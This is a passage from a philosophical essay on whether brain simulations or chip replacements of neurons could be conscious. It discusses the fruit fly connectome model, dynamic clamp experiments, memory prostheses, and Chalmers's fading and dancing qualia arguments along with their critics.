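The morphine example shows that not just any change to a simulation is a counterpart of giving the drug. Suppose a program stores a number for pain and halves it whenever someone switches "morphine" on. This program can't reproduce the poisoning that morphine can cause when pain stops. The timing of the drug matters too. According to Dennett, people who have morphine before an operation say they feel no pain afterwards, while people who have it once the pain has begun often say that the pain is as strong as ever but they no longer mind it. He explains the difference with a flow chart in which signals of injury take two routes through the brain. An older route makes pain hurtful, and a newer one, through the cortex, locates the pain and identifies its kind. Morphine acts mainly on the older route. If signals on that route have already prepared the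 cortex to interpret what follows as pain, the drug can't quickly undo the preparation. A simulation with these two routes might produce the difference without a special rule for it, which the program that halves a number could not do.

It is also hard to know whether anaesthetics work. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. Their patients lay still during surgery and afterwards complained that they had felt every cut. Many were infants and small children, and the doctors did not believe them until a colleague took curare himself and confirmed their accounts. Dennett imagines adding a drug that later erases the memory of the operation. Nobody would complain then, so how do we know that ordinary anaesthetics don't merely paralyse patients and erase their memories?

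Dennett answers by looking at how the drugs work. General anaesthetics interfere with the reticular formation, a brainstem structure that rouses the cortex. Signals from a wound still reach the cortex, but they fade there without having their usual effects. Curare blocks signals from nerves to muscles but leaves the cortex working.

A simulation can reproduce this difference. Simulated curare stops the simulated nerves from moving the muscles, and simulated propofol changes the rhythms of the simulated cortex. Both simulated patients lie still, but we can tell from the program's memory which drug each was given. A functionalist may find this encouraging, but a biological naturalist would expect it too, since any accurate simulation has to reproduce the activity of the cortex. In a human patient, the state of the cortex is good evidence about consciousness because other people whose cortexes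 were in similar states have woken up and described what they felt. To treat it as equally good evidence about a simulation, we would have to assume that the simulated cortex produces experience as a living one does.

Dennett considers two reasons for thinking that no other material could replace the body's chemistry involved in pain. Organic compounds might do things that nothing else can, or the biochemistry might be essential even if something else did everything it does. He dismisses both as implausible forms of vitalism, the old belief that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry. That is too quick, because biochemical processes might turn out to be faster or more compact than anything engineers can build, and that wouldn't be mystical. Seth's arguments for biological naturalism aren't vitalist in this sense either.

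Dennett himself argues that nobody can build a computer that feels pain because our ordinary idea of pain contradicts itself. We think that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain, and also that pain is always awful. Yet patients on morphine sincerely report intense pain that they don't mind. If no consistent theory can respect everything we believe about pain, then neither a robot nor a human being can fit the true theory of pain. Dennett recommends letting brain science discover which states normally produce pain's usual effects and calling those states pain, rather than concluding that people feel no pain. A robot could in principle then have those states. He admits that we also think of being in pain as a plain fact, which a theorist's decision about words can't settle, and he recommends giving up that belief. His conclusion about robots depends on giving it up, which many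 readers will not want to do.

### Do sensors make a difference?

Dennett's flywheel and the sensor in the beaker both connect a program to the world, and some people think such a connection would supply what a simulated mind is missing. Lerchner argues that it can't. He points out that a weather model that receives live instrument readings has better data but does not become the atmosphere.

Lerchner divides what a robot does into three stages. Sensors turn physical forces into voltages and then into numbers, a program turns those numbers into other numbers, and motors turn the results back into forces. In the propofol experiment, the drug affects the probe, the probe's reading sets the decay time, and the program calculates when the simulated neuron fires. Propofol is present only at the first step. Lerchner grants that sensors can link a symbol to the thing it stands for, so the number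 in memory does track propofol. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that computing with such numbers could produce someone who has experiences. He calls this mistake the transduction fallacy.

A functionalist can agree that adding a sensor doesn't turn a simulation into the thing it simulates. Dreams suggest that a live connection to the world doesn't determine whether someone is conscious, since a dreaming person takes in very little through the senses and barely moves. Kanai and Ma allow that consciousness may depend on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. If it does, they say, the simulation must also include counterparts of the body and surroundings, which can be virtual or physical.

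Lerchner also argues that what a symbol stands for has no physical effect in a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. So if a robot running a program were conscious, the chip would have to be conscious because of its material alone, whatever program it ran.

That last step doesn't follow. A phone's alarm rings at seven because of voltages in its chip, but the same chip stays silent if the alarm is switched off. What the phone does depends on how its physical states are organized as well as on what it is made of, and the program changes that organization. Functionalists think consciousness depends on this kind of physical organization. They may be wrong, but their view doesn't require meanings to move electrons, and it doesn't imply that every chip is conscious.

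The remark about the logic gate would also count against brains. A chloride channel stays open because a propofol molecule has changed how the protein moves, not because the patient feels drowsy. Lerchner answers that in a living brain the experience is itself part of the physical process, whereas a computer's symbols get their meaning from an interpreter. That is a claim about how computation and experience each relate to physics, and he would need to defend it whether or not the computer had sensors.

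## A fruit fly's brain simulated from its wiring

If a simulation has a brain's causal structure, changing one part of it should have the same consequences as changing the matching part of the brain. Nobody can check this for a whole human brain, but biologists can begin to check it in the fruit fly. They have a map of nearly all the connections in its brain, and they can switch particular types of neuron on or off in a living fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a running model and compared the effects of such changes in the model and in flies.

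### From a map to a model

The map, or connectome, lists which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers slice a fly's brain thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The corrections to the first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. (It uses an early release of the map. The version that FlyWire, the mapping project, published in October 2024 has 139,255 neurons.)

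Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and follows the equation given earlier, except that its input comes from other neurons' spikes instead of a steady current. All the neurons have the same resting voltage (−52 millivolts), threshold (−45 millivolts) and time constant (20 milliseconds). When a neuron spikes, the input to each neuron it connects to changes 1.8 milliseconds later, by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. The change then fades with a decay time of 5 milliseconds.

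Suppose one neuron spikes and is connected to a resting neuron by 100 synapses. The input to the resting neuron jumps to 27.5 millivolts but fades before the voltage can reach that level, so the voltage rises by only 4.3 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the resting neuron doesn't spike. If two such neurons spiked together, the voltage would rise by 8.7 millivolts, which is enough to cause a spike. If a third neuron, with 100 inhibitory synapses onto the resting neuron, spiked at the same moment, the rise would again be only 4.3 millivolts.

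A map of connections doesn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Other researchers had used software to predict which chemical each synapse releases. Shiu and colleagues treat a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites seem to release GABA or glutamate. They treat all the others as excitatory, including the 7 per cent or so that seem to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, though they admit that this suits those cells less well. Glutamate is also doubtful, because in flies it can excite or inhibit. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

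The 0.275 is the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly a product of the fit, though the wiring also matters. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 versions.

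### Switching neurons on and off

For the largest test, Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which one type of neuron carried a light-sensitive channel, so red light made those neurons fire. They did this for 106 neuron types in the brain's feeding region and checked whether the proboscis lifted. In the model, they made the same neurons fire 50 times a second and watched MN9.

The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Only 14 types lifted the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model's overall accuracy is less impressive than its finding 10 of those 14 while wrongly picking only one other type.

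The researchers also switched neurons off. The model predicted that a fly needs six types of neuron to extend its proboscis to water, and silencing five of the six made thirsty flies extend it less often. Five other types respond to water in the model but were predicted to be dispensable, and four of them were dispensable in the flies.

Some of the model's predictions were surprising. In the model, a little-understood group of taste neurons suppressed feeding unless the simulated sugar was strong, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Living flies behaved as the model predicted. Another prediction concerned two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, which connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group strongly activated the grooming neuron in the model,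 although the synapse counts suggest that both would, and imaging of living brains confirmed the prediction. A possible explanation is that the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. When the researchers silenced those three in the model, the second group activated the grooming neuron, but they had not yet tried this in a fly.

Of the 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent matched what happened in flies. The share falls to 84 per cent without the screen of 106 types, in which "no" was usually the right answer.

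This agreement is evidence that the model shares some of the fly's causal structure. It is better evidence than a match with recorded brain activity, because a film of the activity would match too. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so the agreement is coarse and mostly concerns which cells affect which others, and in which direction.

### Phantom, Usnea and the missing chemistry

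In a living fly, activating a type of neuron called Phantom lifts the proboscis, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom seems to inhibit a second neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, which helps to activate MN9. The researchers suspect that Scapula normally suppresses Roundup, and that Phantom ends this suppression by inhibiting Scapula. In the model, no neuron fires until something excites it, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect.

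A fly needs another type of neuron, Usnea, to respond normally to sugar, but silencing Usnea in the model makes little difference. This is probably because the model leaves out neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act far from the synapse. The researchers suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, so they suppressed a gene that cells use to make them, in Usnea alone. The flies behaved as if the whole neuron were silent.

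The model can't reproduce many other experiments either. A biologist can block dopamine's slower effects on a circuit, but the model lacks those effects because it treats dopamine as ordinary excitation. It has no hormones to raise or lower, and it can't learn to avoid a smell, because its connections never change. Researchers can't starve it of oxygen, because its equations don't include energy use. Moving a synapse to a more distant branch of a neuron would have no effect, since the model treats each neuron as a single point.

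The model also lacks gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells, because the microscope images don't reveal them. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) added some by hand at the neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, in later models of the same kind. The motor neuron for the jump then fired 0.2 milliseconds after each of that neuron's spikes, close to the 0.3 milliseconds measured in flies.

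A programmer can sometimes make up for something the simulation leaves out. Hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons, so making those neurons fire faster could stand in for a day without food, just as one changed number stands for a drug in the drug models. This works only if someone already knows where hunger acts.

### Which details can a model leave out?

Every model leaves things out, which is harmless if they don't disturb what the model includes. Ideally, the model's variables at one moment would determine their values at the next. Philosophers call such a level of description causally closed. In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean argues that a computer on Earth could reproduce a person's experience by simulating the brain only if some description of the brain were causally closed, simple enough to run, and rich enough to fix every detail of the experience. He argues that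 brains have no such level of description.

A description in terms of spikes alone is simple enough, but McLean thinks it is not closed. His main example, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness in mammals. Inside the cell, it helps produce another molecule that can change a neuron's response to its next input in less than a second. So a simulation of spikes may need to include ATP. But ATP's movement depends on temperature, electric fields and other things, so the simulation may need those too, and it soon becomes too large to run.

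McLean also thinks there was no selection pressure to keep the levels separate, because a brain never has to run another brain's program. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but this uses more energy.

One commenter on the essay replied that no interesting system is perfectly closed, and gave the example of a laptop with a wiring fault. McLean accepts that closure comes in degrees, but says that brains have less of it than people expect. Another commenter suggested that fluctuations in ATP might just be a source of error that changes a few spikes without changing what the brain does.

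In the model neuron, a small omitted process can change whether the cell fires, but only when the voltage is already near the threshold. A spike arriving through 100 synapses brings the voltage to a peak 2.7 millivolts short of the threshold, so an extra tenth of a millivolt makes no difference. A spike arriving through 160 synapses brings it to 6.93 millivolts above rest, just below the threshold, and the same tenth makes the cell fire. Whether that extra spike matters depends on what the other cells are doing. In the fly model, making every synapse 30 per cent weaker lowered the accuracy from 91 to 85 per cent, and making them all 30 per cent stronger lowered it to 88. This gives the reply some support, but Shiu and colleagues adjusted the sensory input to compensate, and most of their tests measure only whether a cell or a muscle responds.

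Some omitted processes have systematic effects rather than adding noise. Adenosine builds up while an animal stays awake, so a model that holds it at its average level will never reproduce the sleepiness it causes. But modeling a slow change like this might require only one more variable per brain region, not the path of every molecule. The examples of ATP and Usnea show that a good simulation needs more than spikes, but not that the list of additions is endless. McLean's case rests on there being so many candidate processes that some probably matter.

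He argues only that a practical computer probably couldn't reproduce the same experience as a particular brain, and he leaves open whether a simulation could be conscious at all. The argument doesn't help Searle, whose objection applies to a simulation at any level of detail. It is mainly a problem for functionalists, because if consciousness depends on causal structure, they need to say how detailed a simulation of that structure must be. A model that predicts behaviour well might still be too coarse.

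### Fly brains in simulated bodies

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported. The company also said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain.

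Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is the model from 2024, with an existing model of the fly's visual system attached. The brain and body run alternately, 15 milliseconds at a time. They are connected by only a few of the more than a thousand neurons that carry signals down from a real fly's brain. One sets the forward speed, for example, and two others steer. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control the legs. Eon Systems describes the visual activity as "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does, and says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

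The video shows that a brain model built from wiring can choose and steer ready-made movements. Silencing the simulated steering neurons would presumably stop the fly from turning, but only because the engineers had connected those neurons to the steering. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

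Lifelike walking is weak evidence that a model has a fly's causal structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulated fly body that walks and flies under the control of a trained artificial network. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a fly's body the nervous system of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected "brain" in place of the worm's would have done just as well.

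Muñoz Arias tried to find out how much of the fly's behavior comes from the wiring itself, using two newer maps, one of a female and one of a male, that include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The model built from each map has about 160,000 neurons. In every run, sugar made the simulated fly extend its proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons resisted the push, and this reflex nearly always survived when simulated motors or springs replaced the simulated muscles. But the wiring couldn't keep the fly standing on its six legs without tipping over, and the fly walked only with an added controller.

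Shuffling the maps gave some idea of which details mattered. For feeding, it made little difference which individual cells were connected, as long as the same types of cell were. Shuffling the number of synapses in each connection almost silenced MN9. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which navigated by smell but had failed to when its wiring was scrambled. The navigation turned out to come from a hand-written rule that used a single number from the network. These results come from a preprint with one author, and other groups have not yet repeated them.

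Mineault writes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. A functionalist can agree with both claims, because these models lack much of the causal structure that lets a fly stand, learn or get hungry. So if living flies have experiences and today's simulations of them don't, that would not count against functionalism.

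## Neurons replaced by electronic parts

Shiu and colleagues compared simulated flies with living ones, but no signal passed between the two. Other scientists have connected simulated neurons to living ones, so that a number computed by the simulation helps determine whether a real cell fires.

### A calculated current in a living cell

The usual method is the dynamic clamp, which Sharp, O'Neil, Abbott and Marder described in *Dynamic clamp* (1993). An experimenter puts a fine glass electrode into a living neuron and connects it to a computer, which repeats three steps thousands of times a second:

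1. It measures the cell's voltage.
2. It calculates the current that would flow at that voltage if the cell had some extra channels or an extra synapse.
3. It passes that current through the electrode.

The calculation in the middle step is usually

I = g × (V − E)

V is the cell's voltage, g is the conductance of the imaginary channels, and E is the voltage at which no net current would flow through them. Suppose g is 10 nanosiemens, E is −75 millivolts and the cell is at −55. The difference is 20 millivolts, so the electrode draws 200 picoamperes out of the cell, and the voltage falls. When the cell reaches −60, the program calculates a current of 150 picoamperes, whereas an electrode replaying a recording of the earlier current would still draw 200.

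Sharp and colleagues worked with neurons from a crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty cells that controls the stomach. They made a cell respond as it would to GABA, and they joined two cells with inhibitory synapses that existed only in the program. In 1996 Sharp, Skinner and Marder reported that two cells joined this way could fire in alternating bursts when each also received another calculated current. In 2002 Le Masson, Renaud-Le Masson and colleagues simulated a whole inhibitory neuron and connected it to a living neuron from the thalamus, which also received signals from a model of the eye's output. The strength of the model neuron's inhibition affected how faithfully the living neuron passed those signals on.

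With this equipment, the simulated propofol described earlier could act on a real cell. Changing the 5 to a 10 in the program would make a living neuron fire later, even though there is no propofol in the dish.

A machine running this model can delay a crab neuron's spike, although Searle wrote that a formal model's only causal power is to produce the next stage of the formalism. He could answer that the electrode causes the delay, and would do so with any program that produced the same numbers. That is true, but the neuron would also respond the same way to the same current from a real synapse.

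The dynamic clamp doesn't reproduce everything a channel does. Calcium flowing into a neuron through real channels changes the voltage and also acts as a chemical signal inside the cell, where it can trigger transmitter release or strengthen a synapse. An electrode can supply the electrical effect of a calcium current but not the chemical signal, because it doesn't bring in calcium.

### A memory prosthesis and an artificial synapse

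In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) tried something similar in people. Their patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming new memories. The patients looked at a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded neurons in two neighbouring regions, CA3 and CA1. CA3 sends signals to CA1, and they fitted a mathematical model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's.

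They then used the model to work out a pattern of electrical pulses for each patient and delivered it to CA1 while the patient looked at the picture. This improved short-term memory by 37 per cent and recognition of the pictures in a later test by 35 per cent.

A 2024 study by Roeder, She and colleagues, from the same research programme, had more mixed results. Fourteen patients received pulses meant to help them remember particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and picture type, sometimes for the worse.

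The device, though called a prosthesis, didn't replace any part of the hippocampus. It sent pulses to the patients' own CA1 cells, which presumably did the remembering. The results suggest that a calculated pattern of firing can be close enough to the brain's own for living tissue to use it. They don't show whether the calculation could replace the tissue. They also don't show whether it could produce consciousness, because the patients were already conscious before the device was switched on.

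The prosthesis and the dynamic clamp both act on cells electrically. Keene, Lubrano and colleagues (2020), in *A biohybrid synapse with neurotransmitter-mediated plasticity*, built a device that responds to a chemical. They grew dopamine-releasing cells on a transistor made from a conducting plastic, using a cell line from a rat adrenal tumour rather than neurons. When dopamine reaches the transistor's gate and the gate has a suitable voltage, each molecule gives up two electrons. Ions then move into or out of the plastic channel and change how well it conducts. Part of the change remains afterwards, much as a synapse can stay stronger or weaker after use. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* presents the device as a first step towards hardware that can adapt to living tissue.

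This is closer to what dopamine does in a brain than the propofol sensor in the beaker was, because the dopamine itself changes the part whose conductance serves as the strength of the synapse, with no program in between. But the plastic responds to dopamine because dopamine gives up electrons easily, whereas a receptor binds dopamine because of its shape. Similar molecules such as noradrenaline should therefore affect the plastic too.

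Artificial parts can already take over some of the causal roles of neurons and synapses. Philosophers have asked what would happen to someone's experience if artificial parts took over all of those roles.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that experience is an organizational invariant. He claims that any system with the same causal organization as a conscious brain, in enough detail to determine everything it would do or say, has exactly the same experiences, whatever it is made of. This includes "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. He makes this claim about the actual laws of nature and accepts that one can imagine a world in which it fails.

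The argument starts from the opposite assumption, that a system of silicon chips, called Robot, has the same organization as Chalmers's brain but has no experience because it is made of silicon. A series of imagined systems links the brain to Robot. In the first, a chip has replaced a single neuron. It has tiny sensors for the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron received, calculates what the neuron would have done, and sends out the same signals. In the next, chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons and communicate by a digital link, with chemical signals only where they meet living cells. The series is long, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and it ends with Robot.

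Each chip does what its neuron would have done, so every system in the series behaves the same way. Suppose they are all at a basketball game, where the original brain has a headache and sees bright red and yellow uniforms. If Robot, the system made entirely of chips, experiences nothing, then experience has to disappear somewhere along the series.

Conscious experience could vanish all at once as neurons are replaced. A surgeon could then switch a whole field of experience off and on by swapping one neuron for a chip and back again. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump, and any particular place for it would be arbitrary.

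Experience could instead fade. Joe, a system about halfway through the replacement, would then have only faint experiences. He sees a tepid pink and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. But because he has the same organization as the original, he talks about the bright red uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge. If judging is something that a system does, he also judges that the red is bright. Joe is conscious and rational, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this too strange to accept, so he rejects the assumption that Robot has no experience.

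Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their behaviour and judgements change with it. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that something has gone wrong with how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning works as well as anyone's.

Searle had described the case differently in 1992. In his version the patient realizes he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could be this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when he was enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't believe the chips are thinking it. This is a good answer to Searle's version, but it doesn't rule out Joe, who has no such thought and is simply mistaken.

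According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), the philosopher Ned Block thinks it natural to say that something has gone badly wrong with Joe's mind, because Joe's introspection gives false results. Chalmers says that nothing has gone wrong, because Joe's organization is unchanged, but the dispute is about whether organization is all that counts. A sceptic who distrusts Robot's claim to see red will also ask why Joe's claims are more trustworthy. Mogensen agrees that this part of the argument needs a firmer basis, though he adds that something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case.

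Mogensen's own objection is that the experience may neither fade nor suddenly vanish. Suppose that seeing the game is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the pattern has to be in neural tissue. As chips replace the neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is activity in a brain. Similarly, if someone replaces the planks of a wooden fence with metal ones, there may be no fact halfway through about whether it is still a wooden fence. In the same way, it would be indeterminate whether Joe had the original vivid experience or none, but he wouldn't have a faint one.

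Accepting this means accepting that there can be cases in which there is no fact about whether someone is having an experience. It is much harder to believe that a headache could be indeterminate in this way than that a fence could. Mogensen calls his assumptions plausible but controversial. His objection shows that a biological view can avoid Joe's strange mistakes, but the view then has a different odd consequence.

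### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, Robot might see blue where the original sees red. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility.

Suppose the original brain sees red, its silicon counterpart sees blue, and we divide the series between them into ten equal stretches. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes couldn't lead from one to the other, so the experience changes noticeably in at least one stretch. The systems at the two ends of that stretch differ in at most a tenth of their parts.

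Suppose a surgeon makes a silicon copy of that tenth of the brain in the system at the start of the stretch. The surgeon installs the copy as a backup, with a switch that connects either the living circuit or the silicon one to the rest of the brain. The person sees the apple on the desk as red when the living circuit is connected, but switching to the silicon one makes the person nearly identical to the system at the end of the stretch, who sees the apple differently, perhaps as blue. Flipping the switch back and forth therefore makes the apple's colour "dance" between the two.

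But the person doesn't notice. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so it produces no surprise and no thought that the apple has changed colour. Even while staring at the apple, the person would report a steady red. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the colour the person sees really does stay the same.

He adds that if such unnoticed changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time. A brain constantly replaces its molecules while its cells go on doing the same work. We assume this doesn't make our experience flicker because we think we would notice, but someone who accepts dancing qualia has given up the assumption that we would notice. A biological naturalist can reply that the new molecules are of the same kinds as the old ones, so this is a much smaller change than replacing neurons with silicon.

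Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects the argument. He thinks it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same before and after the change. This seems right if introspection depends on receiving a signal. We would then expect the person not to notice a difference, since Chalmers set up the case so that no signal changes.

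Some critics, including Seth, also mention experiments on change blindness, in which people fail to see large changes in a picture. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a blog post, points out that these experiments mostly involve changes that people weren't attending to, while the person with the switch is looking straight at the apple, so missing the change would be much stranger. Chalmers once thought the dancing argument was stronger than the fading one, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading argument.

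### What else a neuron does

Both arguments assume that each chip has the same causal role as the neuron it replaces. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that this role is so demanding that perhaps only a neuron could fill it.

A neuron receives chemicals from its neighbours and fires or doesn't fire, and a chip with sensors might be able to do the same. But neurons also make nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes. It can affect nearby cells even if they share no synapse with the neuron that made it, and it widens blood vessels. So the chip would have to make the gas in the right amounts and let its neighbours' gas through. It would also have to interact with astrocytes, star-shaped cells that take up and release chemicals around synapses, and respond to ATP and adenosine, which a model of spikes leaves out, as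 discussed for the fly's brain. Over days and weeks, it would have to grow some connections and lose others.

Cao counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond next time. The chip must therefore match all of the neuron's future responses as well as its next spike. It must also do so quickly enough, and Cao notes that simulating even less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes a lot of computing.

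Heat is a problem too. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about a quarter of a billionth of a watt for each neuron. Even if each replacement chip used only a millionth of a watt, 86 billion of them would give off 86 kilowatts, about as much as thirty electric kettles. The heat would change how the remaining living cells behaved long before all the neurons had been replaced.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, emphasizes the electrical rhythms and fields that spread across large groups of cells. Each neuron adds a little to these fields by moving ions across its membrane, and the fields may affect when neurons fire. A chip that replaced a neuron and exchanged the right signals at every synapse could still fail to contribute to the fields as the neuron did.

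The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta reaches a similar conclusion in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She writes that a perfect equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate" and would go well beyond Chalmers's electronics (quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*).

Chalmers had already considered the possibility that silicon can't do a neuron's job. If so, he says, his principle is unaffected, because it applies only to systems that have the brain's organization. Cao agrees that this part of her case is compatible with the principle. She asks whether other materials could have that organization.

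That protects the principle, but using it to show that a computer could be conscious also requires showing that a computer can have the brain's organization. Chalmers defends the principle, while Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Chirimuuta give reasons to doubt that a computer can have that organization.

Their objection is strongest near the start of the series, when the first chip has living neighbours that need real nitric oxide. It gets weaker towards the end, when no living neurons remain. Chalmers says that the other brain cells would be replaced too if they play a part, so nothing left in the brain would need the gas. The chips would still have to affect one another as neurons do through the gas, but digital messages could carry that influence. So a silicon brain with the right organization might be possible even if nobody could make one by replacing one neuron at a time. Chalmers's arguments,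 however, depend on the systems in between. He replies that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary for his principle to hold only for those.

### Hearts that only pump

Lerchner compares replacing neurons to replacing hearts. An artificial heart pumps blood, so people call it functionally equivalent to a natural one. But a natural heart also exchanges signals with the nervous system and releases hormones, including ANP, which makes the kidneys get rid of salt and water. Lerchner says that patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle problems throughout the body because the device reproduces only the function its designers selected. He thinks this is even more true of a chip that copies a neuron's electrical firing. In his view, the replacement would remove the metabolism that experience requires, so the loss of experience would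 not be mysterious.

The comparison with the heart is a good warning against assuming that the function we noticed first is the only one. It also shows that other functions can be found by measurement. Doctors can measure a patient's salt and water, and some have given patients with artificial hearts a related hormone through a drip, after which the patients passed more urine. They didn't first have to decide whether the hormone was part of what a heart is "really" for. If the brain around Lerchner's chip needed more than electrical signals, that failure would be detectable too, because the patient would think or behave differently. The chip would then not have kept the neuron's role, so Chalmers's argument wouldn't apply to it. Lerchner also needs to show that experience would be lost even if every such effect were kept, and the comparison with the heart can't show that.

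### Seth on living brains

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that it is difficult, and probably impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is. A neuron has to maintain itself while it signals, continually rebuilding the material it is made of. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production, and Seth regards it as arguably a defining feature of life.

Seth gives an example from the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. He says a perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism, which silicon is not suited to. He concludes that only another living neuron could replace a neuron seamlessly, and that the replacement argument therefore "fails at its first hurdle".

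The example doesn't quite show this. Other cells receive the neuron's spike, not its waste, so a chip could keep a running total of the waste the neuron would have built up and fire when the total got high enough. The dynamic clamp already does something similar when it supplies the current of a channel that isn't there. The total might be very hard to calculate correctly, and if the waste leaks out and affects other cells, the chip would have to reproduce that effect too. These problems might make the chip hard to build, but they don't show that it needs its own metabolism.

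Seth also has a positive reason for connecting consciousness with life. He thinks that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals, and that the brain constantly corrects this guess. The brain makes such guesses about the body too, including its heartbeat and blood oxygen, and uses them to keep the body alive. Seth suggests that emotions and moods, and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive, are how we experience this regulation. The regulation extends to the metabolism of single cells, so he thinks it may be inseparable from living material. He says he has no conclusive argument for this.

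Kleiner doubts that the properties Seth lists are unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing, the guessing and correcting Seth describes, to design new AI systems. Some chips work in continuous time, and there are robots with bodies. If self-maintenance is useful to organisms, it may be useful to machines too. A biological naturalist who ties consciousness to one of these properties may soon have to call some machine alive. They could avoid this by repeatedly switching to whatever machines can't yet do, but then they would have no settled theory.

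Kleiner proposes a definition of biological naturalism that would avoid this. Functionalists in the broadest sense hold that some formal description fits everything that can feel pain, and that a thing can feel pain because it fits the description. Biological naturalism would be the view that there is no such description. Engineers build things to a description, so on this view the design of something they built could never be what made it conscious. This definition is clear, but it seems stronger than Seth's view. He doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, and he thinks it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

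Even if only living things have the properties on Seth's list, those properties may not matter for consciousness. The blog post replying to Seth quotes the philosopher Matthias Michel, who points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast may minimize free energy (roughly, keep their errors of prediction small) as well as people do. People also go on breathing and fighting infections under general anaesthesia. So these processes are not enough for consciousness. They might still be necessary, as oxygen is necessary for a match to burn. Comparing lit and unlit matches in the same room wouldn't show this, because both have oxygen around them.

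### Which roles does a mind need?

A functionalist can agree with nearly everything Cao and Seth say about neurons and reply that a replacement has to keep only the roles that matter for the mind. Even Cao allows that some of the brain's properties, such as its pinkish-grey colour, are not functional. Nitric oxide is more likely than colour to matter for the mind, but the claim that it does still needs an argument.

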